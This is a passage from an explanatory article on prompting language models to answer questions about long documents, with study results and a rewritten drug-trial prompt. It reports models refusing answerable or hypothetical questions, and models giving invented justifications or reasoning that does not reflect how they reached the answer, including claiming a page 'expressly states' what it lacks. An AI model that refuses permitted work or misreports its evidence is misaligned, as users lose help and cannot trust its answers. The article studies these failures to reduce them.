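Adding examples with expert answers to the prompt made one answer about adherence more informative. Without the examples, the model wrote that both groups in a nursing-home study had "good compliance" with all the products. The paper supports this, but it tells a doctor almost nothing. With the examples, the model wrote that compliance with the supplement was good and that daily intake averaged about 400 kcal. The figure was available both times, and the instruction to include everything should already have covered it. The expert answers included numbers wherever the papers gave them, and the model followed that pattern.

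The rise from 61% to 70% is about 12 more correct answers out of 135, and several answers often came from the same paper, so chance could account for part of it. Gains of 8 to 15 points on the other three tasks make a real effect more likely.

The researchers also tested how well the model used the right text when it didn't have to be found first. With exactly the right passages but no examples, the model's accuracy on adherence was 77%, so 23% of its answers were still wrong or inadequate. The version with examples scored lower, at 70%, but it relied on whatever passages the selection step had found.

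Examples didn't help everywhere. When the researchers used them in the selection step instead, accuracy on adherence was 55%, compared with 61% without examples. They also tried adding paragraphs the experts hadn't marked, as examples of text that didn't answer the question. These paragraphs often did answer it, and the prompts worked better without them.

Examples also don't make up for putting the passage at the end of the prompt. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, adding five examples to prompts with that layout raised accuracy only from 54.5% to 57.6%. Putting the passage first, with no examples, gave 69.3%.

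In an early test with long documents, Anthropic got the best results by giving Claude 2 many examples and space to make notes. This raised its accuracy from 93.9% to 96.1%, removing 36% of the errors. Accuracy may have dropped slightly for facts at the very end of the document, possibly because the examples came between those facts and the answer.

Current models follow instructions much better than text-davinci-002 did, so they may need examples less. Anthropic still calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control the format, tone and structure of a reply. Its guide recommends varying the examples so that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns.

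### The trial question, rewritten

The original prompt was the trial report followed by "Does this report show that the drug is well tolerated?" Its layout was already right. A fuller version could look like this:

> *[The whole trial report, between tags that mark its start and end]*
>
> Here is a good answer to a question about a different trial: "Yes. Four of the 200 patients on the drug left because of side effects, against 5 of the 200 on placebo. The investigators recorded side effects in all 400 patients and found no severe ones."
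>
> I'm a doctor deciding how far I can rely on the report above. Does it show that the drug is well tolerated? Judge the evidence yourself rather than just repeating the investigators' description of it. Consider everyone who started treatment, including patients who left early.
>
> Begin with "Yes" or "No". Then give your reasons in two or three sentences, with the numbers for both groups.

The sentence about patients who left early probably does the most to prevent the over-literal "Yes". But only someone who already suspects that dropouts matter would write it. A reader with less experience of trials could still say what the answer is for and what form it should take, and ask the model to judge the evidence.

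No one has tested this prompt, and each of the three failures could still occur.

| Failure | A reply that could still occur | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored question | No. The trial compared a new drug with a placebo in 120 patients. Eighteen patients left the drug group and 4 left the placebo group. | It gives a verdict and then a summary, and never explains how the numbers lead to "No" |
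| Invented justification | No. Eighteen of the 60 patients on the drug left because of side effects, against 4 of the 60 on placebo. | The report gives no reasons for the dropouts |
| Over-literal reading | Yes. Forty-two of the 60 patients on the drug finished the trial, and their side effects were mild. | It mentions the patients who left only by implication and still treats "mild" as the answer |

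The new prompt may even make the invented justification more likely. The example contains the words "left because of side effects", and a model that copies it could give the same reason for the 18 dropouts. The numbers would be right, so a doctor who checked them against the report might not notice that the report gives no reason. A second example could show an answer about a trial that gives no reasons for its dropouts. The prompt could also tell the model what to do when the report leaves something out.

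## Asking for quotations, reasoning or "not stated"

The rewritten trial prompt could still lead the model to invent a reason for the 18 dropouts. To prevent this, the reader might tell the model to quote its evidence first, think step by step, check its answer, say when the report doesn't give a reason, or just "be accurate". Researchers have tested versions of all these instructions, and each can cause errors of its own.

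### Quotations before the answer

A model can draw on everything earlier in the sequence, including its own reply so far. If it first copies the sentence on dropouts, the copy sits directly before the answer instead of thousands of tokens back. Du and colleagues propose this to counter the effect of length, but the gain they measured for Mistral came from moving the recited evidence into a new, short prompt. A quotation in an ordinary reply leaves the long document in place, so it may help less.

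Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) describes an early test of quoting within the same reply. Anthropic took a government publication too recent to be in the models' training data, cut it into sections, and had Claude write multiple-choice questions about them. It then shuffled sections into documents of about 75,000 and 90,000 tokens. It kept only the questions that Claude Instant 1.2, the main model in the test, could answer from the right section alone. Given only an unrelated section, the model picked the right answer 34% of the time, against 25% for guessing, so some questions probably contained clues.

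In every direct comparison, copying relevant quotations into a scratchpad before answering improved accuracy and made replies only slightly slower. It's hard to say how much quotations help on their own, because the gain for Claude 2 described earlier came from a prompt that also included worked examples.

A much smaller change had a much larger effect on the next model, Claude 2.1. *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* (Willison, 2023) reports that Anthropic raised the model's score from 27% to 98% by starting its reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". The test asked about single sentences buried in very long texts. The added words didn't indicate where the sentence was, so the model could probably already find it but tended not to answer. The same opening could do harm when the document doesn't contain the answer, because it commits the model to quoting something.

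In its 2026 guidance, Anthropic still recommended asking for quotations first with long documents, saying they help the model ignore irrelevant text, but it gave no figures for this. Newer measurements of a similar request are mixed. Banerjee and colleagues compared prompts that asked only for an answer with prompts that asked for the line numbers of the evidence and then the answer. The table adds up their results for two-link questions, such as the one about Brandade, in texts of 200,000 to 500,000 characters. Each model had 64 tests with each prompt.

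| Model | Correct, answer only | Correct, with line numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64 | 62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 40 |

Asking for evidence helped the Gemini and Claude models, made little difference to GPT-5, and made GPT-4o much worse. Part of GPT-4o's decline may come from other differences between the prompts. The answer-only prompt allowed strong logical inferences, while the evidence prompt told the model to use only the context and to answer "NA" if the context didn't contain the answer. The text never states that Brandade contains fish, so a model that followed the evidence prompt literally would have to answer "NA". A lawyer who demands a citation for everything may likewise lose some sound inferences.

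A request for evidence can also make a model more open about a mistake without preventing it. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) tested this on images with misleading cues, using a prompt that asked the model to give evidence first and to acknowledge the cue. In one set of 40 images, errors in which the model didn't mention the cue fell from 6 to none, but the model still gave the wrong answer for 39 of the 40. Across 12 comparisons, errors increased in seven and decreased in three. Results may differ for documents, but a reply that shows its evidence isn't necessarily more accurate.

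### Exact quotations that don't support the claim

A program that checks quotations against the document needs to tolerate some differences in capital letters and symbols. *Verifiable by Construction* also accepted quotations with an ellipsis in the middle. This is convenient but risky, because "side effects were ... mild" would match "side effects were rarely mild".

A quotation that matches the document doesn't necessarily support the claim. In the same study, models answered questions about clinical guidelines and wrote a quotation after each claim. Claude Opus 5 gave an exact quotation for nearly every claim, but a model judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. Outright contradictions were rare, and usually the claim contained a detail that the quotation left out. For example, Opus 5 wrote that a woman should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from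 the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation recommended aspirin for this purpose but didn't mention the 12th week.

Other claims were stronger than the quotation, applied to more patients, or treated an association as a cause.

The missing support was often elsewhere in the text. A second model searched the guideline sections that Opus 5 had received and found a passage for 316 of the 345 claims with an unsupported detail. Including these would raise the share of claims counted as supported from 37.1% to 85.1%. The higher figure is probably too high, because the program checked only that the new passages were genuine, and the second model alone judged whether they supported the missing detail.

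The researchers then changed one instruction. They had originally asked for a short passage copied from the source, and now asked for a passage that supported every point in the claim. Among claims with an exact quotation, the share with full support rose by 11.3 percentage points on average. The next table shows the effect on all claims, including those without a quotation.

| Model | Fully supported, original prompt, average of three runs, % | Fully supported, new prompt, one run, % |
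|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 79.9 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4 | 88.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.7 | 82.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.2 | 54.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2 | 46.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.8 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.0 | 8.3 |

The average of three runs is a fairer baseline than the first run alone, because most of these models scored below their average in the first run. Against that average, the new prompt still helped every model in the table except GPT-4.1 mini, which attached quotations to fewer of its claims. The quotations also became about 27% longer, so readers had more to check.

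Shorter claims might help too. Where Opus 5 gave quotations, they fully supported 59.3% of claims with fewer than 25 words and 28.1% of claims with 35 words or more. A reader could ask for one fact per sentence, each with its own quotation. Length isn't the only factor, though, because GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported 81.0% of its short claims.

Models may also quote only part of the evidence. In one version of the test by Banerjee and colleagues, the text did state the second fact, for example that a dish contains fish. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash cited each of the two sentences at least 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the first sentence 64.6% of the time and the second only 21.4%.

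The wording of the request also matters. "Which sentence shows that the drug caused the dropouts?" assumes that such a sentence exists. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) describes how a model can respond to such requests by endorsing a false claim and supplying a sentence that isn't in the document. It would be better to ask what the report says about why patients left, since the answer could then be "nothing".

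### Reasoning step by step

Reasoning helps for much the same reason as quoting. Once a model has written that Brandade contains fish, it can use that fact in the next step instead of making both inferences at once.

Banerjee and colleagues took the prompt that asked for line numbers and added an instruction to reason briefly. On two-link questions, this improved all ten models they tested, by 12.3 points on average. The gains ranged from 2.4 points for GPT-4.1 to 25.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On one-link questions, the average gain was only 2.2 points, and three models got worse.

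Reasoning without a request for evidence did better still, scoring 27.2 points above the prompt that asked only for line numbers. Asking for evidence therefore seems to lower scores by about 15 points on these questions, even when the model reasons. As before, the cause could be the fixed format or the instruction to use only the context. Someone who needs both a good inference and checkable evidence could ask for the answer first and then, in a second request, for the supporting passages. However, the model may then choose passages to fit the answer it has already given.

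Many current models already reason before answering, so telling them to probably adds less. GPT-5 gained only 5.9 points from the prompt without citations, while GPT-OSS-120B gained 68.8.

Reasoning can also lead a model away from the document. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, a Claude model often treated documents as parodies when they conflicted with what it had learned. For the trial question, a model might reason that patients usually leave trials because of side effects, then state this as the report's finding. The written steps may not reveal the mistake, since they may not be what produced the answer.

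### Asking the model to check its answer

Suppose a model has answered "Yes, side effects were mild", and the reader asks it to check this against the report. The model finds the sentence in the report and repeats its "Yes". The check fails because it only confirms that the sentence is there, and the problem is the information that the sentence leaves out.

In a second pass, a model can also accept the first answer too readily. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave four open models a suggested wrong answer and varying amounts of evidence. Even with complete evidence, the odds that a model adopted the suggestion were about four times as high when it was worded confidently as when it was hedged.

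The evidence still mattered much more than the wording of the suggestion. Replacing neutral text with complete evidence raised accuracy by 87.3 points when the suggestion was hedged, 83.4 when it was confident, and 75.1 when a user insisted on it. So a model given the right passage will usually reject a wrong first answer. But first answers tend to sound confident, so it would be safer to check them by putting the document and the question into a new prompt without the first answer. If the two answers differ, a person can look at the passage.

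*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found a similar problem when it tested models as checkers of legal citations. The models tended to approve pages that discussed the right topic but didn't support the claim, and they sometimes wrote that a page "expressly states" something it didn't contain. Such an invented justification could reassure a lawyer who had been right to doubt the citation.

The researchers rewrote the prompt to target these errors. They asked the model to check whether any quoted words appeared on the page and whether that page supported the claim. They also told it not to write "expressly states" unless the page contained the statement or a close paraphrase, and they included an example of a wrong page from the right case. Depending on the model and dataset, the checkers caught between 6.5 and 35.5 percentage points more of the hard cases. On one dataset's easy cases, where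 most models already caught over 95%, the gain was only 0.7 points. A stricter checker may also reject some good citations, so a law firm should test it on both good and bad ones.

A model can also use a second pass to look for more text. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) tested this on 1,248 wrong answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini had given without reading all the necessary paragraphs. A separate request let the model choose up to two more paragraphs, and the model then answered again. The new answer exactly matched the reference answer in 13.9% of cases.

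Even when the researchers supplied the missing paragraphs, only 335 of the 1,248 answers (27%) became exact matches. Exact matching is strict, so some of the other answers may have been acceptable. The researchers also used the reference answers to choose the cases. A reader doesn't have those answers, so has to notice that something is wrong before asking for a second search.

### Permission to say "not stated"

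People usually ask questions they expect to have an answer, and models have learned from text in which an answer usually follows a question. Telling a model that it may decline to answer makes it more likely to reply "the report doesn't say".

Summers-Stay, Bonial and Voss tried this on GPT-3 in *What Can a Generative Language Model Answer About a Passage?* (2021). They used a *New York Times* story and 25 questions about it, which John McCarthy had proposed as a test in 1976. In the story, two robbers push a furniture salesman, John J. Hug, down a freight elevator shaft in Brooklyn because they are dissatisfied with the $1,200 he has given them. A third tries to crush him with the elevator car, which stops about 12 inches above him.

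The researchers compared three prompts:

- The first contained only the story and the question.
- The second also told the model to read the passage and answer based on what it had read.
- The third added, "If there is not enough information to answer, say so."

The best of the six GPT-3 models got 21, 20 and 19 questions right with these prompts. A drop of two questions is too small to mean much, especially since the researchers considered about five of the answers to the first prompt debatable. For the other models, changing the prompt changed the score by at most three questions.

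The effect was clearer on questions the researchers had added. With no instructions, the best model almost always gave a confident answer to questions that assumed something false or that the story couldn't answer. When asked why there was an airplane in the furniture store, it said the airplane was a display. It also said that a sea captain had founded the Seaman's furniture chain, although the story doesn't say so.

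When it was allowed to decline, the model answered all the questions of these two kinds correctly. But it then refused to speculate on most questions about what might have happened if events had gone differently, many of which it had previously handled well. For example, it had replied that if Mr. Hug had been Superman, he could have flown out of the shaft. It also sometimes said there wasn't enough information when there was. Summers-Stay and colleagues don't give counts for these errors, so the size of the trade-off isn't clear.

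The same thing could happen with useful questions. A tenant might ask a hypothetical question such as "What happens if I stop paying in March?", and the lease may well cover the consequences. A model that treats every hypothetical question as unanswerable would be over-literal.

### When the text is insufficient

Whether a model should decline to answer depends on what the text contains. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a text sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so a model can apply it without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one example in its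 prompt, labelled 93% of 115 difficult cases correctly.

The researchers found that models were less likely to decline when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is expected, since the text often contained the answer. But when the text was insufficient, the models still often gave wrong answers instead of declining.

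Forcing models to decline whenever the text is insufficient would also lose some right answers, because the leading models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the model already knew the answer or could fill a gap in the text from memory.

How much this drawback matters depends on why someone is asking. For a general question about a film, a right answer from memory is still useful. But if a tenant asks about a lease page that doesn't mention notice, a correct guess of two months isn't much use, because the tenant can't rely on it. A tool for answering questions about leases should therefore decline more often than a general assistant, even if this lowers its score on a test that counts only right answers.

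Joren and colleagues also tried a more flexible rule. A small program combined the label for whether the text was sufficient with the model's own estimate that its answer was right, and withheld answers that scored below a threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions

accuracy when answering = right answers ÷ questions answered

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 right, so its accuracy when answering is 75%. If the program withholds 20 of those answers, including 5 correct ones, accuracy rises to 92% but coverage falls from 80% to 60%. That trade-off might be acceptable in a hospital but not in a library catalogue.

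In the tests, the combined rule raised the accuracy of Gemini, GPT and Gemma models by 2% to 10% on the questions they answered. The sufficiency label gave Gemma no extra benefit on one difficult dataset. Training models on examples with the answer "I don't know" was less successful, because the models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined to answer.

These models are now old, but newer ones also decline questions they could answer, especially when they are given only retrieved passages. Banerjee and colleagues ran a larger version of their test on research papers, with 200 questions and a prompt that allowed the answer "NA". When they added the paper's title to each passage before searching, GPT-5's refusals of answerable questions fell from 27% to 20%, and those of the other four models fell by 5 to 9 points. Some of the refusals were therefore a reasonable response to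 a poor search, and without permission to decline, the models would probably have guessed instead.

Refusals can also make a weak system look better than it is. In the smaller test, 12 of the 50 questions had no answer in the papers, so the systems that declined too often scored well on those 12. Anyone comparing prompts should count correct and wrong refusals separately.

For the invented trial, the reader could add, "If the report doesn't give a reason for something, say so, and still answer my question from what it does give." The first part should make the model less likely to invent a cause for the dropouts. Without the second part, the model could reply that the report doesn't state whether the drug is well tolerated, which is true but leaves out the dropouts, which the doctor most needs to know about.

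### Simply asking for accuracy

A general request for accuracy doesn't tell the model what to do differently, and it can backfire. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, looking for conclusions that were broader than the original. A summary could broaden a conclusion by dropping the description of who took part, changing "was associated" to "is associated", or turning a finding into a recommendation.

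They compared a plain request for a summary with a prompt telling the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and with another telling it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained at least one broad conclusion of this kind. Twenty of the original abstracts did.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
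| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Overall, the request for accuracy almost doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). For example, if half of the summaries had a broad conclusion without the request, about 66% would have one with it. The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference overall.

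The effect varied widely between models. DeepSeek's count rose by 41, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 7. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they didn't test this.

The researchers tested only one way of asking for accuracy, and they tested it on summaries rather than answers to questions. They also counted all broad conclusions, whether true or false. One summary changed the finding that coffee "did not result in" more extra heartbeats to say that it "does not significantly increase" them, which many readers would accept. Still, "the drug is well tolerated" is the same kind of conclusion, and the trial included only 60 people on the drug.

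In other tests, more specific requests worked better, such as telling a model to find a passage for every point in a claim or to check a particular page. A doctor could ask the model to state which patients each finding covers and to use the past tense for results. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers build the past tense into their summary tools, though they didn't test this either.

### The remedies side by side

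The tests behind this table used different questions and scores, so the sizes of the changes aren't comparable between rows.

| Remedy | Failure targeted | Measured change | Remaining error | Side effect | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy quotations first, with worked examples | Missed evidence | Claude 2 rose from 93.9% to 96.1% | 3.9% wrong | Slightly slower; sometimes worse on facts at the end | Claude Instant 1.2, Claude 2 |
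| Start the reply by promising the most relevant sentence | Missed or withheld answers | 27% to 98% | 2% wrong | Could force a quotation when nothing is relevant | Claude 2.1 |
| Ask for line numbers | Unsupported answers | Two-link questions: Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 29 to 40 of 64, GPT-4o from 52 to 29 | Incomplete citations | Can discourage sound inferences | Eight commercial and three open models |
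| Ask for visual evidence and acknowledgement of cues | Errors from misleading cues | Errors up in 7 of 12 comparisons, down in 3 | 39 of 40 wrong in one set | More errors in some tests | Models that read images, including Qwen2.5 |
| Ask for quotations that support every point | Invented justification | Support for quoted claims up 11.3 points on average | 46% of Claude Opus 5's claims lacked full support | Longer quotations; fewer from GPT-4.1 mini | 14 models |
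| Reason step by step and cite lines | Missed inferences | Two-link questions up 12.3 points on average | GPT-4.1 gained only 2.4 points | Three models did worse on one-link questions | Ten models |
| Hedge the first answer before a second pass | Repeated errors | Odds of adopting a wrong answer about a quarter as high | Some wrong answers still accepted | Could weaken a right answer too | Four open models |
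| Check the cited page itself | Approval of bad citations | 6.5 to 35.5 points more hard cases caught | Some wrong pages may still pass | May reject good citations | Several models, including GPT-5 |
| Choose more text after a known error | Missing evidence | 13.9% of errors corrected | 86.1% not corrected | Someone has to spot the error first | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini |
| Permit "not enough information" | Invented answers, false assumptions | All questions of these kinds right | 6 of McCarthy's 25 questions wrong | Declined most "what if" questions and some answerable ones | GPT-3 |
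| Withhold answers when text and confidence are weak | Wrong answers | Accuracy when answering up 2% to 10% | Errors even with sufficient text | Some right answers lost | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Gemma 2 27B |
| Add document titles to passages | Needless refusals | Refusals down 5 to 9 points | 17% to 24% of answerable questions still refused | Slightly longer passages | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three open models |
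| Forbid inaccuracies | Overgeneralised summaries | Odds of a broad conclusion 1.9 times as high | Broad conclusions in 24% to 93% of medical summaries | Made the targeted failure worse in five of six models | Six models |
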